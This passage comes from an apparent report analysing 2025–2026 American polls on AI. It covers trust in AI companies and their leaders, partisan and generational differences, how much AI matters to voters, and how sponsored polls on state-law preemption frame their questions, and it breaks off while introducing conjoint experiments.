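This may also explain why Pew's results stayed flat over roughly the same period. Almost everyone in Pew's surveys picks one of the three answers, and people without a firm view can choose "equally concerned and excited." Quinnipiac's question has no middle answer, so its results may change when undecided people take a side, even if Pew's do not.

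### Technology, firms and leaders compared

Quinnipiac's September poll is better than separate polls for judging whether people dislike AI leaders more than AI, because it asked the same people both questions. It found that 74% distrusted the leaders, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives. Even if everyone who expected harm also distrusted the leaders, at least 21% of American adults distrusted them without expecting harm on balance, so their distrust doesn't come from a low opinion of what AI will do for them.

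One likely reason is that people doubt that AI developers represent their interests. Trend tables from Quinnipiac University (2026) show that 47% of adults in March believed AI development was being led by people or organizations that did not represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 5% in either year believed the leaders did represent their interests, and the share who said they didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. Here too, opinion grew more hostile mainly because fewer people were unsure.

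Many Americans also distrust rules that the industry writes for itself. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said that industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. In the same survey, 89% supported making companies disclose their safety-test results, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. The White House accord two months later promised outside evaluation, but it fell well short of what most respondents wanted because it gave nobody the power to block a system.

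Trust in companies that use AI, as opposed to those that build it, has fallen since 2025 but is still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

Pollsters usually leave the phrase "leaders of AI companies" vague. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (November 2026) asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" without naming any. Many Americans did not know who Altman or Amodei was, so the 74% cannot be a judgment of each leader's conduct. To learn how much of that result concerns AI, a pollster would need to ask the same people the same question about the leaders of banks or drug companies.

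People distinguish between AI companies when pollsters name them, as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the Axios Harris ranking showed. But that ranking measures brand reputation, and a customer can admire a company's product without trusting its chief executive to decide how safe it is.

### Differences between the parties

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2025 the two parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2026 Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, according to Roser's figures from Pew. Pew's national total stayed flat as Democrats grew more worried and Republicans less so. The change coincided with Trump's return to office and tech executives' public support for him, but the surveys do not show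 that either caused it.

The apparent size of the party gap depends on the question. YouGov (2026) found only a small gap on the pace of AI in a late May poll for The Economist. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a large gap in September on how serious the risks are. The Quinnipiac University figures below are from its March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

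| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (June) | 56% | – | 49% | Roser, from Pew |
| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June) | 71% | 59% | 66% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | about 75% | – | about 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Very concerned about AI (March) | 49% | 42% | 28% | Quinnipiac University |
| AI's risks are very serious (September) | 53% | 45% | 29% | YouGov |

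Democrats and Republicans differ more in how concerned they are about AI than in whether they are concerned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, a gap of 11 points. The gap in the share who were very concerned was 21 points. This could matter in Congress, because Republican legislators may hear broad but mild worry from their voters, while Democratic legislators may hear more urgent worry.

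The difference on pace may also have grown over the summer, from 5 points in YouGov's poll to about 25 in AP-NORC's. However, the two polls are a poor basis for measuring a trend because YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a random one. In the May reputation survey by Axios and Harris, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Some people have therefore warmed to AI even though national opinion stayed negative overall.

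Shortly before the midterms, neither party had gained much from public hostility to AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were divided between the two. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Voters in NBC's poll six months earlier were just as unimpressed with both parties. The disapproval of Trump's handling of AI may partly reflect general opinion of him, which would explain why it did not turn into confidence in Democrats.

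Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). They may simply distrust the administration that would write the rules. If so, they could still support a law that gave the job to an independent body, and Quinnipiac's finding of 86% support for independent standards suggests that many would.

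### Why people use AI and distrust its makers

Americans' use of AI has grown quickly, but their opinion of it has stayed poor. Pew found that 49% used chatbots at least occasionally in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, while only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) compares using AI to eating fast food, which many people do regularly while wishing they didn't.

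Many people who use AI distrust the leaders of the companies that make it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 27% said they had never used AI tools and 4% gave no answer, so at least 69% had used them. In September, 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. If use did not fall between March and September, at least 43% of adults had used AI tools and also distrusted those leaders.

Using a chatbot takes very little trust, so these findings are less contradictory than they sound. In the March poll, 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. A person can ask for a recipe or a draft letter, check the result and lose nothing if it is bad. Letting an executive decide when a powerful system is safe takes much more trust, and the user cannot check the decision.

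People also judge AI's effect on the country separately from its effect on themselves. In March, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Someone who finds AI helpful at work can reasonably think that it will hurt other people and that the companies will not pay for the damage.

Worry about AI also persists among people who are familiar with it. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. The first group had only about 200 people, but the difference is too large to be chance. That group was also more likely to be very excited (12% to 3%), so knowledge seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds. These results give little support to companies that expect distrust to fade as more people try their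 products, and Gallup's international findings are similar. Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future.

Quinnipiac's 2025 poll found more use of AI and more optimism about it in high-income households than in low-income ones. In households earning more than $200,000, 35% of people used AI tools very often and 60% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. In households earning less than $50,000, 10% used the tools very often and 59% expected more harm than good. Richer people may like AI because they use it more, or they may both use it and like it because they expect to share in the profits and have less to fear from losing a job.

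## Surveys of young people and what sets their views apart

Young people have a reputation for using AI more than anyone else and also disliking it more, as Abrams (2026) claimed in *The kids are right about AI* in the Washington Examiner. A February poll by YouGov (2026) found that younger adults are more likely than older ones to have used AI. Whether they are also the most hostile to it depends on the survey question. Among young people, the heaviest users dislike AI the least.

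### Feelings about AI and use of it

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports a February and March 2026 web survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29. The adults belonged to a panel that Gallup recruits at random, and 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 were reached through parents on that panel. Respondents rated their agreement with statements that began "Artificial intelligence makes me" and ended with an emotion.

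The share of Gen Z respondents who said AI made them hopeful fell from 27% in 2025 to 18%, and the share who said it made them excited fell from 36% to 22%. The share who said it made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Anxiety held steady at 42%. Curiosity, which Gallup had not measured the year before, was the most common feeling, at 49%. The margin of error was 3.6 points, or about 5 for a change between two such surveys, so the changes in hope, excitement and anger are probably real.

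Young people's use of AI changed little while their feelings about it became more negative. About half used it at least weekly in both years, and 19% never used it in 2026. Among those who never used AI, 59% said it made them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. By these figures, more than a third of the angry young people never use AI, and only about one in eight use it every day. Using AI may make people less angry about it, or angry people may avoid it, and we cannot tell which from one survey. Even among daily users, the share who felt excited fell by 18 points, to 44%.

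Gallup's report has no results on AI companies or their leaders, so the anger it measured was about the technology.

### Trust in executives and fears about work

The August 2026 survey by CNBC and Generation Labs asked 1,088 respondents about their trust in tech leaders. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, 81% did not trust Alex Karp to act responsibly on AI, followed by Peter Thiel (79%), Sundar Pichai (75%) and Dario Amodei (75%). Distrust was slightly lower for Mark Zuckerberg (71%), Elon Musk (70%) and Sam Altman (69%), and lowest for Satya Nadella (65%).

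Amodei came out worse than Musk even though many Americans did not know him. The answer options may explain this. Nadella's 65% distrust and 35% trust add up to 100%, which leaves nobody without an opinion. A respondent who had never heard of an executive probably chose "don't trust," which is a sensible answer about a stranger but isn't hostility. The poll is good evidence that few young adults trust any of these men with AI, but it is a poor measure of which ones they resent.

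In the same survey, 45% expected AI to hurt their careers and 10% expected it to help. Forty percent wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. Sixty percent wanted data center construction to slow down and 15% wanted it to speed up.

A second survey by the same polling firm, finished days earlier, seems to show less unease about AI. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reported that 61% of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 had used ChatGPT in the past month, and 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year before. However, that 71% would include anyone who was uneasy in 2025 and just as uneasy in 2026.

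The Harvard Youth Poll, which Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP) has run since 2000, covers ages 18 to 29. Its latest edition surveyed 2,024 people between September 30 and October 7, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. Of those surveyed, 64% said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). More were worried about rising prices (79%), the power of large corporations (68%) and trade wars (68%), according to Peck and Talev's *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026).

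In Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), a survey of 2,040 people, 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them and 14% expected it to create more. More saw AI (59%) than outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%) as a threat to their job prospects. Young Republicans were nearly as worried as young Democrats, at 59% and 66%. About half of respondents trusted AI for school and work, but only 18% trusted it for mental health support.

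### The same questions put to every age

These surveys covered only young people, so they cannot show that young people's views are unusual. That requires polls with the same questions for adults of all ages. Gallup runs one with Bentley University, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives results by age. The Pew Research Center has asked two more such questions, and a Brookings commentary on Gen Z's trust in AI gives the age figures for one.

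| Opinion | Under 30 | All adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (2023) | 30% | 40% | Gallup |
| AI does more harm than good (2025) | 36% | 31% | Gallup |
| AI does more harm than good (2026) | 47% | 39% | Gallup |
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly (2025) | 30% | 31% | Gallup |
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly (2026) | 20% | 27% | Gallup |
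| AI will reduce US jobs within ten years (2026) | 75% | 79% | Gallup |
| More concerned than excited about AI (June 2026) | 55% | 52% | Pew Research Center |
| AI will have a positive effect on society (February 2026) | 14% | 16% | Brookings, from Pew |

In 2023 young adults thought better of AI than other Americans did. By 2026 they were clearly more negative on Gallup's questions about harm and about trust in business. The all-adult figures include the young, so comparing the two groups understates the gap. If people under 30 are about a fifth of adults, then about 37% of everyone else thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, ten points lower than the share among the young. The differences on Pew's two questions are small enough that they could easily be chance.

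In Gallup's poll, 84% of people aged 45 to 59 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, nine points more than among the under-30s. But Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) describes another poll in which people aged 65 and over were the least likely of any age group to expect job losses, at 63%. Mid-career workers may have the most to lose, since they can't retire yet and retraining is harder at their age.

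Young and older people differ most on how AI will affect creative thinking and relationships. In figures cited by Brookings, 61% of young adults said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58% said it would make people less able to form meaningful relationships. Both figures were roughly 20 points higher than among people 65 and older.

Young people have been more hostile than older people on several questions, but only since about 2025, and middle-aged people are more pessimistic about jobs than young people are.

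### Age, generation and period

An age effect comes from the stage of life people are in. If people dislike AI because they are looking for a first job, they should dislike it less once they have a career, and the next twenty-year-olds looking for work should dislike it too. A generation effect, or cohort effect, comes from when people were born and stays with them. Someone who grew up on Instagram might still be wary of technology companies at 50. A period effect comes from an event that affects everybody at about the same time, such as the release of ChatGPT.

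A single survey cannot separate these effects. Even a long series of surveys has difficulty, because of a simple identity:

birth year = survey year − age

Any two of a respondent's age, year of birth and year of survey determine the third. A steady trend that looks like the effect of growing older can therefore always be described instead as a mixture of generation and period effects. To choose between these descriptions, researchers have to make an assumption that does not come from the survey, for example that opinions stop changing with age after 40.

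In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who said AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Over two years, two of the twelve birth years in that group turn 30 and leave, and two new ones join. Even if nobody who left held this view and everybody who joined did, the share would have risen by only about 17 points. The actual increase was 20 points, so unless sampling error inflated it, some people who stayed in the group must have changed their minds. In practice, the newcomers cannot have differed so completely from the people they replaced, so most of the increase probably came from people changing their minds.

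This points to a period effect that was stronger among the young. Between 2025 and 2026 the share rose by 11 points among under-30s, the largest increase in any age group, and by 8 points among all adults. The same events may have upset young people more because they were starting out in life or because of how they grew up. The best way to find out would be to interview the same people repeatedly for ten years or more. If today's 25-year-olds were still unusually hostile at 35, that would be evidence of a generation effect. If they became less hostile while new 25-year-olds became hostile, that would suggest an age effect. Gallup and Ipsos, which conducts Harvard's poll, both keep standing panels and could do this.

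### Proposed causes

Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested to Axios that the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers. Young people's answers are consistent with this. Among employed respondents in Gallup's survey of 14- to 29-year-olds, the share who said AI's risks at work outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. Almost half of students seeking a bachelor's degree had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, according to another Gallup study cited in California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds*.

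It is less clear that AI has taken many of these jobs. Axios reported that unemployment among college graduates under 29 had risen from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022, a small increase. In the poll that Talev described, 3% of young adults said an employer had replaced them with AI, and another 24% said they knew someone who had lost a job this way. The second figure could result from fairly few layoffs, because dozens of friends and relatives can hear about the same one.

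Economists also disagree about AI's effect on jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both results could be correct. The Danish study looked mainly at people who already had jobs, so it could miss a fall in hiring at companies that need fewer beginners. Both studies predate the much more capable models of 2026.

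Hiring may also be weak for other reasons. Companies hired too many people in 2021, and some now prefer not to train beginners, especially when staff work from home. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 60% of hiring managers use AI as an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes because stakeholders accept it more readily than the real reasons. If so, employers have helped to turn young people against AI even where AI was not the reason they lost a job or couldn't get one. Weak hiring can't fully explain young people's hostility, though. Middle-aged people expect more job losses than the young do, yet Gallup found hostility to AI growing fastest among the young.

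School is another possible source of resentment. Eight in ten respondents in Gallup's survey thought AI tools were likely to make it harder for them to learn in the future, and more expected AI to hurt their critical thinking than to help it. But schooling is probably not the main cause, because school pupils were less worried than Gen Z adults. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of pupils expected harm to learning, compared with 83% of the adults. Pupils also used AI more, with 56% using it at least weekly, compared with 48% of the adults. Worry about learning may come from people who look back at school, or who fear losing skills at work.

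There is less evidence for the argument that young people saw what Instagram and TikTok did to their friends and expect the same from AI. Their fears about relationships are consistent with it, but the CNBC results are not. If experience of social media were decisive, Zuckerberg should have been the least trusted executive on the list. He was close to the middle, less distrusted than the heads of Google and Anthropic. A better test would compare heavy and light social media users of the same age.

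Resentment of billionaires has more support. In Harvard's latest poll, 54% favored a yearly 2% tax on household wealth above $50 million, including 42% of young Republicans. Harvard's director of polling, John Della Volpe, said in an interview that young people around the world are deeply concerned about "corruption, concentrated power, and whether their voices matter" (Boles, 2026, *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*). This resentment grew out of poorer prospects. In 2003, 74% of college students expected to be better off than their parents, compared with 28% in 2026. Harvard interviewed students both times, so aging cannot explain the fall.

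Much of the distrust may come from general gloom rather than feelings about AI in particular. Only 9% of Harvard's respondents thought the country was heading in the right direction, and about two-thirds or more disapproved of each party's members of Congress. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Talev that young people were "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and that AI was an easy thing to blame. But young adults' trust in businesses to use AI fell by ten points in a single year, and the country's mood was already bad when that year began, so something specific to AI probably changed as well.

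### Votes, protest and sabotage

Young voters moved sharply toward the Democrats in the November 2026 midterms. About seven in ten voters under 30 backed the Democratic House candidate and three in ten the Republican, according to the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters (WGAU, *How America voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). In 2024, the same age group had split about evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris.

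Young voters had limited influence because only about one in ten voters was under 30, roughly half that age group's share of the adult population. A group that makes up 10% of voters and favors one party by 40 points adds about 4 points to that party's national margin. That is enough to decide close races, but AI could account for much of those 4 points only if it affected young people's votes far more than anyone has measured.

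Some of the swing also came from young Republicans losing interest in voting. In a Harvard survey before the election, 34% of them said they would definitely vote, down from 46% in 2022, while young Democrats held steady at about 50%. Among all young people, the share fell from 40% to 33%. The Democratic lead was 21 points among registered young voters and 37 points among likely ones.

Most young voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) found that in March, 68% of voters aged 18 to 22 disapproved of him, compared with 75% of those aged 30 to 34. YouGov's *Alliance for Youth Power September 2026 youth survey* (2026), which covered 3,310 young voters in battleground states, found that their main concerns were inflation and the economy, and that many also worried about corruption.

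Young people rarely name AI as their top national concern. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked 2,018 people in the spring which national issue concerned them most and let them answer in their own words. The published list has separate entries for issues that only 1% mentioned, including housing, crime, and jobs and unemployment, but none for AI. AI could still influence votes indirectly, through anger about living costs or corruption, and a candidate could connect AI to those issues.

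Most young people also don't express their anger through organized politics. In the same Harvard survey, 13% had attended a political rally or demonstration of any kind in the past year, 22% had advocated a political opinion online, and half agreed that people like them have no say in what the government does. That sense of powerlessness could limit protest over AI on campuses as well as elsewhere. More of the resistance may be happening at work. Fortune reported that 44% of Gen Z workers admitted to sabotaging their employer's introduction of AI, compared with 29% of all workers. The figure is so high that it probably includes people who just refused to use a tool. Resistance at work puts pressure on employers and the companies that sell to them, but not on legislators.

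## How much AI matters to voters, and who pays for the polls

Few Americans, young or old, name AI as a main worry, even if they distrust AI companies. Published figures for how much AI matters to voters range from 1% to 81%, mainly because pollsters measure importance in three different ways.

### Three kinds of question

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, at most 1% gave an answer about the advancement of computers or technology in any month from April to October 2026. People are counted only if they think of AI unprompted, and they may think first of prices, a war or the president.

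When a poll asks people to choose from a list of issues, the results depend on which issues the pollster includes. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a July Pew survey that asked 3,554 adults which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates discuss. Half answered in their own words. Of these, 27% named an economic issue, 4% healthcare and 2% technology or AI, while 27% gave no answer. The other half chose from five topics or "other," and 47% of them picked the economy and 19% healthcare. AI was not one of the five topics, and it does not appear among the published write-in answers under "other."

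Even when a poll lists AI as an issue, AI can look trivial if people may choose only one. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in contested House districts, 1% picked AI as the top priority for Congress. Housing also got 1%, although few politicians would say voters don't care about it.

The third method has people rate one issue at a time, so AI doesn't compete with other issues, and the figures are far higher. In Pew's July survey, 49% were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but at most about one in 25 of them named technology or AI in the open-ended question. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reported that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI. This isn't directly comparable to the 84% of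 registered voters who called the economy very important to their midterm vote in Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). "Important" is a weaker answer than "very important," and someone who wants a candidate to have a plan for AI may still vote based on prices.

The same caution applies to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), in which 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, since acting on that preference could mean voting for the other party. Ratings show how many voters might be receptive if a candidate raised AI, while open-ended questions show how many are already thinking about it.

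### The last readings before the midterms

Voters' top concerns in every late survey were issues other than AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported on October 29 that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. A week earlier, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) described an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same about ending the war. AP-NORC found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP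 Voter Poll* (2026).

Gallup's monthly surveys show no rise in AI's importance to the public over the campaign. The October survey came after the Hugging Face break-in and many warnings in September about AI's dangers. If alarming news were enough to make AI a leading national concern, that survey should have shown it.

Legislators respond to what they think voters care about, so their staff's views matter too. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers in April which issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% put AI or data centers in the top three, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living.

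### Is opinion on AI broad but shallow?

In December 2025, after Politico reported that some Democrats wanted their party to be loudly anti-AI, an article called *What the public really thinks about AI* argued that those Democrats had misread the polls and that Americans were uneasy about AI but did not hate it. In a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic data firm, 40.1% were optimistic about AI and 35.6% pessimistic. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have the world's most advanced AI, and 56% wanted the government to spend more on AI research. AI was not a priority either. When AP-NORC asked people to name five problems for the government to work on in 2026, only 3% mentioned technology, AI or social media. Three-quarters of voters had heard little or nothing about new data centers in their communities.

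The article also answered Josh Marshall, who wrote in Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect* that "everyone basically hates it." Marshall relied on a Pew finding that only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. But only 35% expected a negative effect, and almost half gave neither answer.

The political scientist Andy Hall took the argument further in a post that Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) republished in May. AI ranked 29th among Americans' most important issues in a survey by David Shor, who runs Blue Rose. Hall pointed out that Americans had disliked social media for ten years, with protests and a shooting at YouTube's headquarters, but no meaningful political action had followed. He predicted that a real populist backlash would come only once unemployment moved by about two percentage points and people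 blamed AI for it.

Voters' views of the parties also suggest that opinion on AI is not yet settled. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on September 15 that Republicans led Democrats by 42% to 40% on handling AI in a New York Times/Siena poll, the only issue on which they led. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. Trump spent part of September attacking AI "doomers," which may have reduced trust in his party, but the 15-point difference between the polls' leads more likely means that many respondents were guessing. When Daniller and colleagues offered people the option of agreeing with neither party's AI policies, 51% chose it.

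Some of the December evidence has weakened since. Navigator Research's survey of 1,000 registered voters that month found 49% favorable to AI and 41% unfavorable. By October 2026 the two shares were almost equal, though sampling error could explain the shift. Quinnipiac's polls show a clearer rise in opposition to local data centers. Hall's comparison with social media is also weaker now, because the states won their settlement from Meta three months after his post. That was political action, though it did not go through Congress, since most state attorneys general are elected politicians.

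AI may also have more political force than its low national rank suggests. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from Blue Rose's spring polling that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. It could still rank 29th if the list is long and economic worries fill the top. Guns and abortion have decided many votes without leading national lists, because some people care about them intensely. AI does not yet have a comparable group of committed voters, or at least no poll has found one.

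An issue can also start to matter more to voters suddenly. Discussing their own AI poll, staff at The Argument, a political magazine, recalled that polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. They thought a crisis could make AI matter more to voters in the same way. The comparison is limited because the end of *Roe* changed the law for millions of women at once, while the AI incidents of 2026 harmed few voters directly.

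On balance, the argument that voters' opinions about AI are shallow was still right about national politics in November 2026. It was weaker in places with a proposed data center, where AI affects people's bills and surroundings and where national polls include too few residents to measure their anger.

### Public Citizen's memo

Many of the polls that reach legislators come from groups with a stake in the result. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, an April 2026 memo from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, collects 23 polls and warns lawmakers against siding with the industry. It asserts that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment" and that polls from the past decade agree, but the oldest poll it lists dates from December 2021.

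The polls support part of the memo's case. They show large majorities for regulation, but none shows overwhelming opposition to developing AI. The closest to that is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. In that survey, 57% opposed developing "expert-level AI" under current conditions, but only 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. The other 40% wanted a halt until developers could prove it controllable and safe.

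The memo's selection of polls is also one-sided. Five of the 23 come from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation. One of those five found that 76% preferred a candidate who, in the memo's paraphrase, supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large," so that answer option included an argument for regulation. The memo cites Gallup's findings on safety rules but leaves out those on American leadership and research spending. It also omits how low AI ranks among voters' concerns, which a lawmaker would want to know.

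### An industry poll

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24, 2025. Morning Consult first asked who was winning the AI race and how concerning it would be if China were. It then asked whether respondents agreed that a national standard was important to give companies clear rules and keep the country competitive. After these questions, 71% chose a single national policy and 29% chose "50 individual states mandating their own development policies." The published results show no option for people who weren't sure.

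Respondents then read a series of statements about the harm that fragmented state laws would do to startups and national security. Only one later question mentioned an argument for state regulation, that federal regulation is too slow. When the pollster repeated the original choice, support for a national policy had risen to 75%, and TechNet put that figure first in its summary. Five months earlier, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) had reported 76% support "after learning about" AI laws. The arguments changed few minds in November, so the wording of the choice and the questions before it probably influenced the result more than the arguments did.

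TechNet's summary also altered one finding. In the poll, 68% agreed that state and local authorities lacked the expertise to set "national security standards" for AI and should not set them. The summary dropped the word "national," which made agreement with an almost obvious statement look like a rejection of state security rules in general.

### The same dispute in three polls

Congressional Republicans were trying that month to add preemption of state AI laws to a defense bill, so several pollsters asked about preemption at nearly the same time. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group critical of preemption, commissioned a poll from YouGov. YouGov also asked 14,928 adults its own question and published the answers on November 26 (YouGov 2025). The totals below for YouGov's own question assume that the answers are in its usual order, from strong support to "not sure."

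| Poll | What it asked about | National policy or preemption | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | No option shown |
| YouGov | The federal government blocking states from passing AI laws | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Congress blocking state AI laws through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |

YouGov did the interviews for the last two polls, so a difference between polling firms cannot explain the gap in their results. The mention of a military spending bill probably explains some of it, because it gives people a second reason to object. YouGov's own question is the most neutral of the three. Neither side had a majority on it, and almost a third of adults were undecided.

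A person could consistently give the majority answer in both sponsored polls, because she might want one good national law and still oppose blocking state laws when Congress has passed nothing to replace them. TechNet asked about a national policy without describing it, and YouGov did not mention one, so neither poll shows whether voters would trade state laws for a strong federal law.

Groups that, like Public Citizen, oppose preemption have framed the issue around children. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70% of voters said Congress should not stop states from regulating AI, because this could roll back protections for children online. In a poll by Demand Progress, another advocacy group, 70% of Democratic voters said Democratic leaders should oppose a preemption bill. Public Citizen's April memo included the polls by Common Sense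 Media and the Institute for Family Studies but not YouGov's neutral question or TechNet's polls.

Groups that pay for polls also use them to pressure particular legislators. In May 2026 Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, surveyed likely voters in the House districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan about the preemption bill the two representatives wrote.

### What holds whoever pays

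Support for safety rules does not depend on who sponsors the poll. In a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of respondents favored keeping such rules even if AI developed more slowly. That group, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. The Future of Life Institute, at the other end of the debate, found 73% in favor of slow, heavily regulated development. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, and Quinnipiac's September result on independent standards was similar.

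Polls find distrust of the companies just as consistently. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, and in 2025 Pew found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That result reflects badly on Anthropic too, though it may suit Anthropic better than some of its rivals because Anthropic has called for regulation.

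Few people want the president alone to decide on AI laws. In TechNet's poll, 49% wanted Congress to decide and 17% wanted the president to. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, only one voter in ten thought the president should regulate AI. At the time, the White House was preparing an executive order against state AI laws.

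## Experiments on wording, messages and policy choices

The three preemption polls of late 2025 differed from one another in several ways at once, so they cannot show which difference changed the answers. A pollster could have found out by taking one sample, mentioning the military spending bill to half of it and leaving it out for the other half. If a computer picks each person's version at random, both halves will have about the same mixture of ages, parties and opinions of Sam Altman, and of everything else that nobody thought to measure. A difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must then come from the wording:

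effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

People who distrust AI companies may want more regulation because of that distrust, or fear for their jobs may cause both. Pollsters can't reliably distinguish these explanations with an ordinary poll, because they can adjust only for the fears they asked about.

Much of the message testing that campaigners pay for has the same problem. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. Engagious concluded that one story worked with both groups, starting with present harms such as lost jobs, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with future catastrophe. A dial test is a good way to find out which lines people like, but without a comparable group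 that heard something else, it cannot measure how much the story changed support for a law.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Laws contain many provisions, and people may like some and dislike others. A conjoint experiment deals with this by asking people to choose between packages whose features vary at random. An invented example might look like this:

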